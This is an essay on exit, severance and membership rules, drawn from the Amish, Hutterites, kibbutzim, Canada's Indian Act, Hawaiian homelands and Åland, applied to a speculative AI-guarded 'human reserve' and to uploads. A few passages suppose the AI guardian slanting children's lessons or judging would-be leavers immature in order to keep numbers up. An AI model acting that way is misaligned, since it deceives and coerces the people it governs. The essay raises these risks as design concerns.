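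In *Consenting Adults?*, Mazie (2005) questions whether rumspringa gives Amish teenagers a meaningful chance to leave. He thinks liberals who would leave the Amish alone greatly underestimate what such a chance requires, while those who would reform them don't see how much the state would have to interfere to provide it. He concludes that the freedom to leave is a deeply flawed test of whether a liberal state should accommodate a minority.

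Rumspringa is limited by how little schooling Amish children get. They usually finish school at about 14, so they can spend two years trying the pleasures of the outside world without being prepared for most of its jobs. Wang (2015) used US census records, which identify speakers of Pennsylvania Dutch, and found that Amish adults tended to have less education and lower earnings than former Amish. This alone does not show that schooling helps people leave, since some may have returned to school after leaving.

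The Supreme Court's 1972 decision in *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, which exempted Amish children from high school, is a better test. *Religious prohibition and sacrifice* (2020) treats the ruling as a sudden change in policy and studies its effects. The evidence suggests that keeping children out of high school helped the Amish exclude people with little commitment to the church. It also made members' time less valuable outside the community, and the group grew through higher fertility. The restriction therefore worked partly by making the alternatives worse, which is what Baccarini and Perhat objected to in Meliha's case.

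### A child's right to an open future

The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the best-known argument against such restrictions in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980). He argues that some rights belong to children only "in trust". A ten-year-old cannot yet choose a career, a spouse or a religion, but adults can violate her right to do so by making the choice impossible before she grows up. Feinberg compares this to cutting off a baby's legs, which violates in advance the baby's right to walk on the pavement. He concludes that parents should send a child into adulthood with as many opportunities as possible.

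*Yoder* was one of Feinberg's main examples. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Three fathers, two Old Order Amish and one conservative Amish Mennonite, refused to send their 14- and 15-year-olds to high school, and a court fined each of them five dollars. As *The Accommodation Regime* explains, they argued that high school teaching and social life conflicted with their faith. According to FindLaw's summary, the evidence showed that the fathers sincerely believed obeying the law would endanger their own and their children's salvation, and that the Amish continued to train their children informally for rural life.

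The Supreme Court sided with the fathers. Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that the state had a strong interest in producing capable citizens and self-supporting adults, but thought one or two more years of school would add little. The Amish had supported themselves for centuries. He also saw no evidence that people who left the Amish became a burden on society, and thought their practical skills and habits of hard work made this unlikely.

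Burger argued that an extra year or two of school might be necessary to prepare a child for modern life, but not for life in a separate farming community. Feinberg objected that this assumes we know which life the child will lead. Nobody knows that at 14, and schooling that suits only one of those lives helps to decide it. Justice Byron White, who agreed with the result, also noted that some Amish children might want to become ballet dancers or nuclear physicists.

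Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part. He objected that the Court had weighed the parents' interests against the state's and largely ignored the children's. "I think the children should be entitled to be heard," he wrote (quoted in The Echo, 2014). Of the three children, only Frieda Yoder had testified that she herself objected to high school on religious grounds. Douglas therefore agreed with the ruling for her father but wanted the lower court to ask the other two children. Burger replied that Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents, not the children, and that nobody had shown any disagreement between them.

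Douglas's proposal would protect a child who already wanted to go to high school. It would do less for a child who had never considered going. A 14-year-old might also find it hard to contradict her father in court.

Critics of Feinberg reply that every upbringing closes some futures. Claudia Mills (2003), in *The Child's Right to an Open Future?*, argues that no parent can keep everything open and that trying to do so has drawbacks. Hours spent on the violin are not available for gymnastics. A child who samples six religions does not find out what it is like to grow up inside one. City parents who never teach a child to milk a cow also make farming less likely, but this is legal. Feinberg himself had recognized part of the problem, which is that parents shape the preferences the grown child will use to choose.

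The reply works against a duty to keep as many options open as possible, but it is much weaker against a duty to make sure that a young adult can still leave. The violinist can take up gymnastics at 20, even if she will never be a champion. Someone who cannot read the language spoken outside may be unable to manage there at all. *The Right to Reasonable Exit and a Religious Education for Moderate Autonomy* proposes such a standard. Schools would have to give children a reasonable ability to leave if membership becomes too painful, but they would not have to turn them into people who rationally choose all their beliefs.

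### Ages and parents' powers in a reserve

Suppose Owen first asks to leave when he is 15. He might want to live outside for a while with his body unchanged, or he might want a destructive upload. If he only wants to live outside, he could come home later, so the reserve can let him do that while he is still young, perhaps at 16 if a family or school outside will take him. A destructive upload could kill him, so he should at least be an adult before anyone offers it.

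The law already has ways to deal with children who mature at different speeds. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) gives a child's views weight according to age and maturity. In England, since the *Gillick* decision of 1985, a doctor may treat a patient under 16 without her parents' consent if she fully understands what the treatment involves. A guardian could assess understanding very accurately, but if it also had orders to keep the population up, it might judge hardly any teenager who wanted to leave to be mature. It would be safer to have a human panel approve early departures and to set an age, such as 18, after which nobody could be stopped from leaving on grounds of immaturity.

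Waiting also has a disadvantage, because the Exes would get further ahead every year. The reserve could protect a girl who had to wait by investing her severance payment outside the reserve when she was 16 and giving it to her when she left.

Parents should have less power over changes to a child than over changes to themselves. In *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), the US Supreme Court said that parents may make martyrs of themselves but not of children who are too young to choose. American courts have often relied on this principle to order blood transfusions for children when their parents refuse on religious grounds. The principle would also rule out uploading a child to keep the family together, except perhaps if she were about to die anyway.

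Enhancement is harder, because waiting can also limit a child's choices. Deaf children who get a cochlear implant in their first few years usually learn to speak much better than those who get one as teenagers, so a child whose parents wait can lose much of the benefit by the time she is old enough to decide. Some brain implants might likewise work best in a brain that is still growing. Parents who agreed to one would give their daughter more choices outside the reserve, but she would lose the right to live at home if it put her over the reserve's limit.

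The reserve could avoid punishing a child who was given an implant by treating her like a child from an edited embryo and penalising whoever arranged the operation. She could remain a member until adulthood, then either switch the device off or leave with a full payment. This would not work for every device. A woman who had thought with an implant since she was two might not be able to manage without it, and the reserve could not wait until a child was 18 to deal with an implant powerful enough to endanger her neighbours.

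Families who emigrate normally take their children with them. A reserve could allow this if the destination had courts and schools that would protect the child, and refuse it if the parents planned to live among competing Exes. A child taken out at six should also be able to come back. The reserve could keep her place open until she was, say, 25, so that she could decide for herself as an adult.

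Schools in the reserve would need to teach children about life outside it more fully than Amish schools do. Amish children see cars, shops and hospitals, while a child in a reserve that covered the Earth might never see anyone who lived differently. Lessons written by the guardian would give her only the guardian's account. Regular calls with people who had left, including those who regretted it, would be harder for the guardian to slant, as long as it did not choose the callers. Ben-Porath would aim policy on leaving at adults rather than children, which respects parents more. But a course offered at 25 comes late for someone who married at 20 without knowing that she could leave.

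### What expelled Hutterites could take with them

Even a well-informed adult needs something to live on after leaving. Hutterites own nothing individually, and a member who leaves a colony has no claim to what he helped produce. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada had to decide whether that was lawful. The Interlake Colony in Manitoba had expelled several men who had turned to another church, and the men asked for a share of its assets.

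They lost because the majority held that members had agreed to the colony's articles, which gave all property to the community and nothing to anyone who left the church. Religion and farming were so closely connected in Hutterite life that the judges would not separate the business from the faith. Justice Louis-Philippe Pigeon dissented, arguing that freedom of religion includes the freedom to change one's religion, and that a man who must give up everything he has worked for is hardly free to do that.

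The majority's argument from agreement is weaker for people born in a colony. A man who joins at 30 with his savings knows what he is giving up, but someone who is baptised after years of unpaid work in the only life he has known has agreed less fully. Under Barry's test, losing a place at the communal table follows from leaving, but losing all the value of twenty years' work looks like a penalty.

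Canadian tax law also treated members as having no share. In *Wipf v. The Queen* (1975), the Federal Court of Appeal held that Hutterites owed income tax only on the subsistence they received, not on a portion of the colony's profits.

Courts gave expelled members more help with procedure. In the late 1980s the Lakeside Colony expelled Daniel Hofer and several relatives, who refused to leave. Christianity Today's *Hutterites Use Courts against Dissident* (1990) reported that a trial judge ordered them off the land, but that they won permission to stay until their appeal if they kept away from several buildings, including the dining hall. Alexi's *The courts may not intervene in religious matters* explains that judges do not decide points of doctrine but do intervene when property or civil rights are at stake. In 1992 the Supreme Court refused to enforce the expulsion because the colony had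 not given the men proper notice and a chance to answer.

One Hutterite rule would be especially dangerous in a reserve. The case before the Supreme Court of Canada showed that the church regarded a member who refused his punishment as having removed himself. If a guardian adopted that rule and Ruth refused to switch off her software, she could be treated as having chosen to leave, and she would have no expulsion to appeal. A reserve should treat someone as having chosen to leave only if she has said that she wants to go.

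### Who leaves a kibbutz

Kibbutzim made their members give up property too, and the economist Ran Abramitzky used them to test whether shared wealth keeps people from leaving. In 1995 there were 268 kibbutzim with about 120,000 members. Anyone could leave, but without a share of the assets. Abramitzky (2007), in *The Limits of Equality*, describes equal sharing as insurance. Young people agree to it before they know how much they will be able to earn. Once they find out, those with the best prospects have a reason to leave.

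In his model, half the members turn out to have high earning power, *H*, and half low, *L*. Each has put wealth worth *K* into the common fund. Equal sharing gives everyone the average of *H* and *L*, plus *K*. An able member who leaves gets *H* and loses *K*, so she stays only if

*K* ≥ (*H* − *L*) / 2.

Suppose an able member of a kibbutz can earn 100 outside and a less able one 60. If they share their earnings equally, each receives 80. A common fund worth 20 to each member raises this to 100, so the able member does no better by leaving. If the fund falls to 10 each, she receives 90 inside and could earn 100 outside, so the kibbutz must pay her more than the others or lose her.

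Abramitzky tested the first implication, that abler members leave, using linked census records from 1983 and 1995 for a 4% sample of Israel's population. More than 20% of kibbutz members left in that period. Members with at least a high-school education were 9.8 percentage points more likely to leave, and those in highly skilled occupations were more than eight points more likely. In the cities, former members earned more than comparable people who had always lived there. People who moved into kibbutzim had been earning less than those who did not, even though kibbutzim screened applicants.

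To study wealth, Abramitzky collected data on 184 kibbutzim. They had supported one another financially until the mid-1980s, when the government's anti-inflation programme suddenly made their loans much more expensive. Regulators then ended the mutual guarantees. Because some kibbutzim had borrowed at worse times, the crisis left some richer than others, largely by luck. Abramitzky found that the richer ones lost fewer members and were more likely to keep sharing equally. One standard deviation more wealth raised the probability of equal sharing from about 14% to 26%. Ideology, which he measured partly by votes for socialist parties, also helped to preserve equality, but it explained less of the variation than wealth did and had no clear effect on how many members left.

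These results fit the model, but the evidence has two weaknesses. The census sample does not identify people's kibbutzim, so Abramitzky could not check directly whether wealth kept the ablest members in particular from leaving. He also measured wealth after the crisis, when a kibbutz might have had a worse credit rating because its best workers had left. In that case, departures would have caused some of the poverty.

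### Paying people to leave

A severance payment would undo some of this holding power. In Abramitzky's model, if leavers can take a fraction *s* of their share with them, the condition for an able member to stay becomes

*K*(1 − *s*) ≥ (*H* − *L*) / 2.

If they can take half, the fund in the example must be worth 40 each instead of 20. If they can take everything, no amount of shared wealth will keep a member who could earn more than the average outside.

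Kibbutzim had to worry about that because members' work paid for everyone's income. In a reserve that lives on robots' output, forfeiture would give a leaver's share of the income to the remaining members, so they would have a reason to welcome expulsions. Paying severance to people who leave removes that incentive.

The right size for an exit payment depends on what members give up by leaving. *AI 2040*'s citizen dividend starts at $1 million a year. At a 5% return, $20 million would pay a flat $1 million a year indefinitely. A member who received that sum on leaving would therefore have the same income either way and could decide based on where she wanted to live. A much smaller payment would pressure people to stay, as the kibbutz and the Hutterite colony did, while a much larger one would pressure them to leave.

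Paying leavers more than an equal share could also cause a run. Suppose a hundred members own a fund of $2 billion, or $20 million each, and every leaver may take $30 million. The first 66 leavers would take $1.98 billion, leaving $20 million for the other 34 members to split. Even people who loved the reserve would have to leave early to avoid being among the 34. Founders could prevent this by capping each payment at an equal share, or by finding outsiders to fund the excess.

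If the reserve paid for each person who left, a couple with five children could collect seven payments by emigrating. Holding the children's money in trust until they were adults would remove the parents' incentive to leave for those extra payments. It would also give a daughter money she could repay if she wanted to come back.

### Leaving a community inside a larger state

All these communities sit inside larger states, which are much of the reason that leaving is bearable. An Amish runaway can call the police, go to a public hospital and take a job in the next town. The Lakeside dissidents could go to a court that their elders did not control. A reserve's members might have no such court, and no outside society that wanted them.

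The people who leave also remain human. Kibbutz leavers did well in the cities because employers wanted their skills, but an unenhanced person who moved among superintelligent machines would probably have no skills to sell. Without the severance payment, *H* would be close to zero for her. The most able members tended to leave kibbutzim first, but the people most likely to leave a reserve might instead be the most curious, or those most willing to be altered.

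Anderson notes that people who leave the Amish tend to live near Amish communities. Someone who leaves before baptism can usually still visit her parents, and if she regrets leaving at 20, she can go home and join the church at 22. Because many young people can reverse the decision for several years, the Amish retention rate of 85% is a poor guide to how many would stay if leaving meant a destructive scan and no right to come back.

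## How protected peoples have decided who belongs

The Amish ask each young person to choose membership. Many indigenous peoples and other minorities with protected land instead decide membership by descent, marriage or length of residence, and members are recorded on an official list. Some of these lists are more than a century old, long enough to see what happens to families like Ruth's when a register decides who may live in a place and who may inherit it. These cases are an imperfect guide because colonial governments imposed many of the rules, often to reduce the number of members, and because the outsiders were also human.

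Canada has one of the longest records. Its Indian Act of 1876 defines who is an "Indian" in law, and the federal government registers the people who qualify, which gives them "status". The Act calls a First Nation community a band and the land that the Crown holds for it a reserve. In *Proposed changes to second generation cut-off are in Liberals’ hands* (Bulowski, 2026), Grace Blake, a Gwichya Gwich'in delegate to the Dene National Assembly, explained that children who lack it may miss out on health coverage and money for their education. Their band may also leave them off its list, and they may have no recognition under its treaty.

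### Losing status through marriage or a profession

From 1869, an Indian woman in Canada who married a non-Indian man lost her Indian status, while an Indian man who married a non-Indian woman kept his and his wife gained it. Canada later said this was because Indian families had traditionally traced legal claims through the father, and because nineteenth-century farming communities had seen non-Indian husbands as a greater threat to their land than non-Indian wives.

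People also lost status through enfranchisement, the legal process that turned an Indian into an ordinary citizen. For a long time, people had to give up status to vote in federal elections, according to paNOW's *Opposition parties back changes to status rules in Indian Act* (2026). Some lost it by becoming doctors, lawyers or clergy, according to a minister's speech published by Indigenous Services Canada, the federal department that keeps the register. Until 1985, a woman lost her entitlement if her father or husband lost his.

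Enfranchisement is the nearest historical parallel to Moravec's escape clause. A man who acquired an education or a right that the law treated as incompatible with membership gave up his membership in exchange. Under the Act as it stood after 1951, someone who left a band could also claim a severance payment, made up of an equal share of the money that the Crown held for the band and twenty years of treaty payments. The government counted each departure as progress because it wanted fewer Indians, not because it feared Indian lawyers.

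In 2026 about 3,500 people were still waiting for status they lacked because an ancestor had been enfranchised. A British Columbia court ruled for such families in *Nicholas* in August 2025. The remedy began in June 2026 but covers only people with a sufficient connection to that province, according to Indigenous Services Canada's *Bill S-2, An Act to amend the Indian Act (new registration entitlements)*. Two cousins with the same enfranchised grandfather can therefore get different results if one has ties to British Columbia and the other only to Ontario.

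### Sandra Lovelace goes home

Sandra Lovelace, a registered Maliseet Indian, grew up with her parents on the Tobique Reserve in New Brunswick. She lost her status when she married a non-Indian in May 1970. After the marriage broke up, she returned to the reserve with her children, though she had no right to live there. The band council would not give her a house because registered members had priority. Her supporters threatened to use force if the authorities tried to remove her, and the council left her alone, which a guardian would not have done.

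Sandra Lovelace complained to the UN Human Rights Committee. Its decision, *Sandra Lovelace v. Canada* (1981), lists what a person in her position permanently lost, including the right to return to the reserve, to inherit her parents' interest in its land and to be buried there.

The Committee could not judge the original loss of status, because the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights had bound Canada only since August 1976, six years after the wedding. It could still judge the continuing exclusion, and it relied on article 27, which protects the right of people who belong to a minority to enjoy their culture with the group's other members.

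The Committee thought that people who were born and brought up on a reserve, had kept ties with their community and wished to maintain them must normally count as members of the minority, whether or not they were on Canada's register. It accepted that a state may restrict who lives on a reserve to protect the group's resources and identity, but said each restriction needed a reasonable and objective justification. It found that Canada had breached article 27, because keeping Lovelace out was neither reasonable nor necessary to preserve the tribe's identity, and the community she wanted to rejoin existed nowhere else. It did not rule on sex discrimination, though one member, Néjib Bouziri, wrote separately that he would have found that too.

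Owen could use much of this reasoning. He was born and brought up in the human reserve, he has kept in touch with his mother, and there is no second reserve where he could find the same community. Even if he validly signed away his membership, a court following *Lovelace* could ask whether keeping him out today is still reasonable. As in Nystrom's case, he would first have to persuade the court that an upload is a legal person. The case helps Tess less than it helps her father because, although she is plainly human and harmless, she did not grow up in the reserve and has no ties there to keep.

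### The second-generation cut-off

In 1985, Canada's Bill C-31 gave status back to women who had lost it by marrying out, and stopped marriage from affecting anyone's status in future. It also split registered people into two categories, as First Peoples Law's *Bill S-2* (2026) explains. Someone registered under section 6(1) passes status on to every child, while someone registered under section 6(2) passes it on only if the other parent is also registered.

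A woman with 6(1) status who has a daughter with an outsider therefore has a 6(2) daughter. If the daughter also has a child with an outsider, that child has no status under the second-generation cut-off. But if she has a child with any registered man, the child has 6(1) status and the count starts again. In a speech published by the Senate of Canada, one senator said that Canada had imposed the rule unilaterally in 1985 to ensure that First Nations people would eventually be assimilated, because lawmakers knew that First Nations people could not survive by marrying only one another.

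Women who regained status were still at a disadvantage, because their families reached the cut-off a generation earlier than the families of men who had married out. Sharon McIvor, a member of the Lower Nicola Band in British Columbia, had a son with 6(2) status. His children with a non-registered woman had no status. If McIvor had been a man who married out, her grandchildren would have had it. In 2009 the British Columbia Court of Appeal agreed that this was discrimination but defined it narrowly, and the law Parliament passed in response fixed only part of it. The UN Human Rights Committee upheld a complaint by McIvor and her son in 2019. According to the law firm JFK Law, a further reform between 2017 and 2019 treated the descendants of women who had married out the same as the descendants of men who had.

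Each reform fixed only the unequal treatment that someone had managed to challenge in court, so other families had to bring the next case. In evidence quoted in a Senate of Canada speech, Cindy Woodhouse Nepinak, National Chief of the Assembly of First Nations, called the government's latest bill another "piecemeal approach". A human reserve that wrongly expelled someone would face the same problem. Readmitting Owen would not by itself settle the status of Tess, or of any children she had while her father was off the register.

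### What a descent rule does to numbers

Such rules change a group's size faster when more members have children with outsiders. Take a group of 100 in which every couple has two children and half the members partner with outsiders. The 50 who partner with each other form 25 couples and have 50 children. The other 50 form 50 couples with outsiders and have 100 children. The next generation has 150 members if one member parent is enough, but only 50 if both parents must be members.

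If a share *p* of members partner with outsiders, the group's size changes each generation by a factor of 1 + *p* under the one-parent rule and 1 − *p* under the two-parent rule.

The cut-off needs two kinds of member. Let *x* be the number of full members, who correspond to section 6(1), and *y* the number of limited members, who correspond to 6(2). Assume that the same share *p* of each kind partners with outsiders. Couples in which both partners are members have (1 − *p*)(*x* + *y*) children, all of them full members. Full members with outside partners have 2*px* children, who are limited members. Limited members with outside partners have children who do not count at all. So the next generation contains

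full members: (1 − *p*)(*x* + *y*)

limited members: 2*px*

After enough generations, both numbers change by the same factor each time. Call it λ. Then λ*x* = (1 − *p*)(*x* + *y*) and λ*y* = 2*px*. The second equation gives *y* = 2*px*/λ. Putting that into the first, dividing by *x* and multiplying by λ gives

λ² − (1 − *p*)λ − 2*p*(1 − *p*) = 0.

The positive solution is the long-run factor. The first row of the table uses a real figure from the Lovelace case. Canada told the UN Human Rights Committee that between 1965 and 1978 an average of 1,012 marriages a year were between two Indians and 958 were between an Indian and an outsider. So of the 2,982 Indians who married in an average year, 958, or about 32%, married an outsider.

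| Share partnering with outsiders | One parent is enough | Second-generation cut-off | Both parents required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 1.32 | 1.08 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The cut-off shrinks the group only when more than half its members partner with outsiders. At exactly half, numbers eventually hold steady.

The decline can also start late. Suppose 10,000 full members adopt the cut-off and three-quarters of them partner with outsiders. Their children would include 17,500 members, and the founders might think the rule was generous. But 15,000 of those children would be limited members, and the next generation would have only 8,125 members. By the fifth generation there would be about 4,500. From the same starting point, the one-parent rule would have produced about 164,000 members by then, and the two-parent rule about ten.

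In a speech in Canada's House of Commons, recorded by openparliament.ca, an MP predicted "fewer and fewer status Indians in each generation" under the cut-off, and said that in some regions status could disappear within decades. On the assumptions above, this is right for a community where most people partner with outsiders, but not for a population that marries out as rarely as status Indians in Canada did in the 1970s. Most members of a small band can easily end up with outside partners, because so many of the possible partners at home are cousins.

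The calculation assumes two children per family. With three, every factor in the table would be 50% larger, enough to turn the decline at 0.75 into growth. The calculation also holds *p* constant, although a shrinking group offers fewer partners, which raises *p* and speeds up the decline. It leaves out people who join by adoption or leave by choice, and it doesn't allow for unrecorded fathers. Canadian registrars long tended to treat a father whom the mother had not named as an outsider, which raised the effective *p* without anybody marrying out.

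In a human reserve, *p* could rise even if no one met anyone from outside. If the rules treat enhanced people as outsiders, a husband becomes one when he accepts a forbidden implant. Implants are not inherited, so his next child would have an ordinary body, but a two-parent rule would still exclude her. Descent rules make more sense for edited genes, which do pass to children, but even then the guardian could examine the child instead of relying on her descent.

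### The bill to end the cut-off

The government introduced Bill S-2 in the Senate in May 2025 to restore status to the descendants of enfranchised people. More than 60 witnesses told a Senate committee that the bill did not go far enough, according to Anishinabek Nation's *Update on Bill S-2* (2026). Senators then added a one-parent rule, under which status could pass down indefinitely. The Senate of Canada's *Bill S-2, An Act to amend the Indian Act (new registration entitlements)* (2025) contains the text they passed in December 2025.

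All four opposition parties in the House of Commons supported the amended bill. Senator Paul Prosper, who proposed the amendments, cited support from some 500 First Nations (Passafiume, 2026, *Senator, MP, advocate call on Ottawa to pass Indian Act status law*). The governing Liberals wanted more consultation first. Mandy Gull-Masty, the minister for Indigenous services, said in July 2026 that the cut-off must end and promised to push for separate legislation by the end of the year (Murray, 2026, *ISC Minister Pushing to curb Second-Generation Cut-Off Legislation*). On 22 October, the Liberal members of a Commons committee voted against moving to a detailed review of Bill S-2, according to *Carney Government Regresses on Women's Rights* (UBCIC, 2026), a news release by chiefs who campaign for the bill. The bill was still before the House in early November.

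In a speech recorded by openparliament.ca, the government argues that changing the rule without meeting its legal duty to consult would impose another solution on First Nations, just as the cut-off was imposed. That argument has some weight, but the cut-off stays in force during consultation, and families continue to receive refusals under it. The Senate's text already delays the one-parent rule for 12 months after the bill becomes law so that consultation can continue.

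Founders of a human reserve could reduce this problem by letting people keep their membership while it is in dispute. Those who wanted to exclude them would then be the ones with a reason to settle the dispute quickly.

### Who should decide

The duty to consult rests on the idea that a people should decide its own membership. In the United States, that idea prevailed over a member's claim to equal treatment. Julia Martinez belonged to Santa Clara Pueblo, a self-governing tribe in New Mexico, and married a Navajo man in 1941. A 1939 Pueblo ordinance gave membership to the children of men who married outsiders but denied it to the children of women who did. Martinez's children grew up in the Pueblo and spoke its language, Tewa, but they could not vote there or inherit her home, and they had no right to stay after she died.

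In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled that Martinez could not challenge the ordinance in federal court, and did not decide whether it was fair. A 1968 statute required tribes to give people equal protection of their laws. But Justice Thurgood Marshall concluded for the majority that Congress had let individuals enforce the statute against a tribe in federal court only to challenge detention. He reasoned that outside judges might damage a tribe's ability to govern itself if they decided membership cases. Martinez would have to persuade the Pueblo, whose council had made the rule. Justice Byron White dissented because he doubted that Congress had meant to create rights and leave people to seek them from the body accused of violating them. The Pueblo's members voted to change the rule in 2012.

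*Lovelace* was easier in one respect, because the Canadian Parliament had written the rule and a ruling against it took no power away from the Maliseet. Rules that a community makes for itself can be just as hard on families. In 1981 the Mohawk community of Kahnawà:ke, near Montreal, adopted a policy that took away members' right to live there if they married non-Natives. Residents called it "marry out, stay out". Several of those affected sued, and in 2018 a Quebec court ruled that the policy was discriminatory.

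Respect for self-government gives the members of a human reserve a claim to decide who belongs, with some outside review to protect people like Martinez. The guardian has no claim on that basis, because it is not a member of the community and will not have to live alongside its neighbours' children. If the guardian applied founders' rules that no living member could amend, families in the reserve could not change them by vote, as the Pueblo did, or challenge them in court, as in the Mohawk case.

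### Land that only members may hold

In 1921 the US Congress set aside about 200,000 acres of Hawaii for homesteads. A lease costs $1 a year and runs for 99 years, and can be extended to a total of 199. An applicant must be a "native Hawaiian", which FindLaw's *Hawaiian Homes Commission Act, 1920 § 201* defines as someone with at least half their ancestry from the people who lived in the islands before 1778.

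Hawaii's own delegates had wanted a much lower blood quantum. The one-half requirement was a compromise with the sugar industry, according to Civil Beat's *Kahele introduces bill lowering blood quantum for home lands* (2022). The planters had a commercial interest in the land, and a high requirement limited the number of claimants.

Heirs face a lower threshold than applicants. Under current state law, set out in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Successors to lessees*, a lessee can leave the homestead to a spouse, child, grandchild or sibling who is at least one-quarter Hawaiian. If a lessee who is exactly half Hawaiian marries a non-Hawaiian, their children are one-quarter Hawaiian and can inherit. If those children also marry non-Hawaiians, the grandchildren are one-eighth Hawaiian and cannot inherit. Kahele writes in *Prince Kūhiō's Enduring Legacy* that intermarriage left many descendants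 of the original beneficiaries facing displacement.

Hawaii's rule works much like Canada's cut-off, except that marrying back in does less to reverse the loss. In Canada, two parents with limited status have a child with full status, but two parents who are one-quarter Hawaiian have a child who is also one-quarter Hawaiian, however many generations of their family have lived on the homestead.

In 2017 the state passed a law to lower the Hawaiian ancestry required of heirs to one thirty-second, which would let the family of that half-Hawaiian lessee marry non-Hawaiians for four generations before it lost the land. In *Act 80* (2017), the Hawaii State Legislature objected that families were being displaced and homesteads were going to the highest bidder. It also expected lessees to take better care of their houses if their descendants could use them. The change needs the consent of Congress,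 which was still pending in June 2026. That month the governor signed another law, the Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to the Hawaiian Homes Commission Act, 1920* (2026), which would let nieces and nephews with one-quarter Hawaiian ancestry inherit. That change also requires a federal step before it can take effect.

Åland, a group of Swedish-speaking islands that belongs to Finland, protects its land through a "right of domicile" rather than by measuring ancestry in fractions. People need this right to vote for the regional parliament and, as a rule, to own land there. A child who lives on the islands acquires it if either parent has it. Other Finnish citizens can apply after living there for five years, if they speak adequate Swedish. Anyone who moves away for more than five years loses it. Finland kept these rules when it joined the European Union in 1995.

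The lapse protects the islands from absent landlords and from voters who no longer live with the results. It is also gentler than permanent expulsion, because a former islander can move back and apply again. But the five years are a rough estimate of how long someone's ties last, and uploading would make that estimate unreliable. If Owen runs a hundred times as fast as a living brain, five calendar years will feel like five hundred to him. He might forget the reserve long before his right to return lapses, or spend centuries wanting to go home.

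### Colonial rules and human outsiders

The harms in these cases came partly from who made the rules and why. *Acting Indian* (2026), a paper on First Nations citizenship by Pind, Gray and seven co-authors, describes the Canadian framework as "designed to sever kinship systems and replace them with administrative categories". The founders of a human reserve would presumably want its population to last, and might choose a rule that kept families together.

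The other major difference is the danger posed by outsiders. Sandra Lovelace's husband was an ordinary man who could not have endangered everyone at Tobique, so the UN Human Rights Committee had no serious danger to weigh against her claim when it found her exclusion unreasonable. A reserve next to superintelligent Exes would face such a danger, so *Lovelace* is weak authority for letting a powerful mind return. Exclusion also harmed Lovelace less than it would harm someone outside a reserve that covered the Earth, because she could claim provincial benefits in place of the federal ones.

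### Heirs who have changed

In this example, Owen has a sister, Miriam, who stayed at home and has an implant far beyond any limit. Both their parents were full members. Owen has been away for six years and is now an upload. Tess's mother is an outsider, and Tess has never lived in the reserve. The table shows how each rule would treat Ruth's heirs if founders copied it and added nothing.

| Rule | Miriam, enhanced, at home | Owen, uploaded, outside | Tess, unaltered, outside |
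|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's cut-off | Member | Member if the upload is legally Owen | Limited member |
| Santa Clara's 1939 rule | Member | Member if the upload is legally Owen | Member, because her link is her father |
| Hawaii's rule for heirs | Can inherit | Can inherit if the upload is legally Owen | Can inherit |
| Åland's right of domicile | Keeps it | Has lost it | Has never had it |

Miriam keeps her place under every rule in the table, even though she may be the most powerful person in the reserve. None of these peoples had any reason to ask what a member's brain could do, so none of the rules depends on it.

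Owen's result under the three descent rules depends on whether he is still Ruth's son, which is unsettled. If he is not, he inherits nothing by descent, though Ruth could still name him in her will. Åland's rule depends instead on where he has lived.

Hawaii's law has the most useful rule for a family like this, because it treats the land separately from the value of what stands on it. When a lessee dies without naming a successor and leaves children who do not qualify, the state appraises the house and crops, subtracts any debts and pays the children the rest. Whoever takes over the homestead then repays the state. Suppose Owen were Ruth's only child and did not qualify, and Ruth had named nobody. Owen would lose the right to live there, but the reserve could pay him what the house was worth. It could give the house to Tess, who would then owe the reserve that sum.

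Tess might have no way to repay. In Hawaii the department may require a successor to find private financing, which a girl from outside with no income could not do. A reserve could let her repay slowly from her dividend, or cover part of the cost itself to keep the house in the family.

Copies create a problem that none of these statutes covers. If Ruth leaves her estate in equal shares to "my children", and Owen has nine copies when she dies, the ten Owens could claim ten-elevenths of it and leave Miriam with one-eleventh. Inheritance law already handles a similar case by dividing an estate *per stirpes*, or by branch, so that a dead son's ten children split the share their father would have had. If the reserve treated all the Owens as one branch, they would split half the estate, and Owen would gain nothing by copying himself before his mother died.

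Uploads also might not die, so property they own might never pass to an heir and return to the community. A digital son who inherited Ruth's house could own it for a thousand years and rent it to one tenant after another. Hawaii prevents something similar by capping its leases at 199 years, forbidding subletting, and allowing the state to require lessees to live on or work the land themselves. A reserve could let an heir like Owen own the house for five years, following Åland's timetable, and then make him sell it to someone allowed to live there.

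## Whether uploads and other digital minds may enter

A reserve can pay Owen the value of Ruth's house and still keep him out. Whether to admit him is harder to decide. The reserve must also decide whether to admit digital minds that were never human.

### What equal moral status requires

Shulman and Bostrom propose testing any arrangement between humans and digital minds against a principle of substrate non-discrimination. The principle gives two beings the same moral status if they function in the same way, have the same conscious experience, and differ only in that one runs on living cells and the other on a chip. A second principle rules out discrimination by origin, so a mind that engineers designed would matter as much as an upload that functioned the same way and had the same experience.

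If Owen still thinks and feels as he did before the scan, his suffering counts as much as it did then. But this moral status does not give him a right to live in the reserve. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) lists several grounds for treating beings of equal moral status differently, such as different needs, a family tie to one of them, or an overriding practical reason. For example, a society might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to give people less reason to make them.

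The founders would still need a reason other than the chip. Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking whether people would accept the same rule for non-digital minds in similar circumstances. A limit on copying passes this test, because a reserve would probably also restrict a biological man who could copy himself overnight. A rule that excluded Owen even when he could do nothing his neighbours couldn't would be much harder to defend.

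The principle protects less than its name suggests, according to *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, because it covers only conscious beings. Someone who believes consciousness requires living neurons can accept the principle and still hold that Owen has no interests. It also covers only beings that function alike, and an upload that runs a hundred times as fast as a brain does not function like its neighbours. Slowing Owen down would bring him closer to meeting that condition.

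### Reasons to let them in

Admitting an upload, like admitting any returner, is easiest to defend if the upload has accepted limits, such as running at human speed in a single robot body, with no copies. Owen could also cite his tie to Ruth, since many countries admit citizens' relatives partly for the citizens' sake.

Ties need not be between relatives. Shulman and Bostrom consider the view that people owe more to members of their community than to strangers. They point out that this view would favour digital minds that work as administrators, advisers or personal assistants. An AI tutor that had taught half the reserve's children by video would have closer ties there than Tess, who is human but has never visited.

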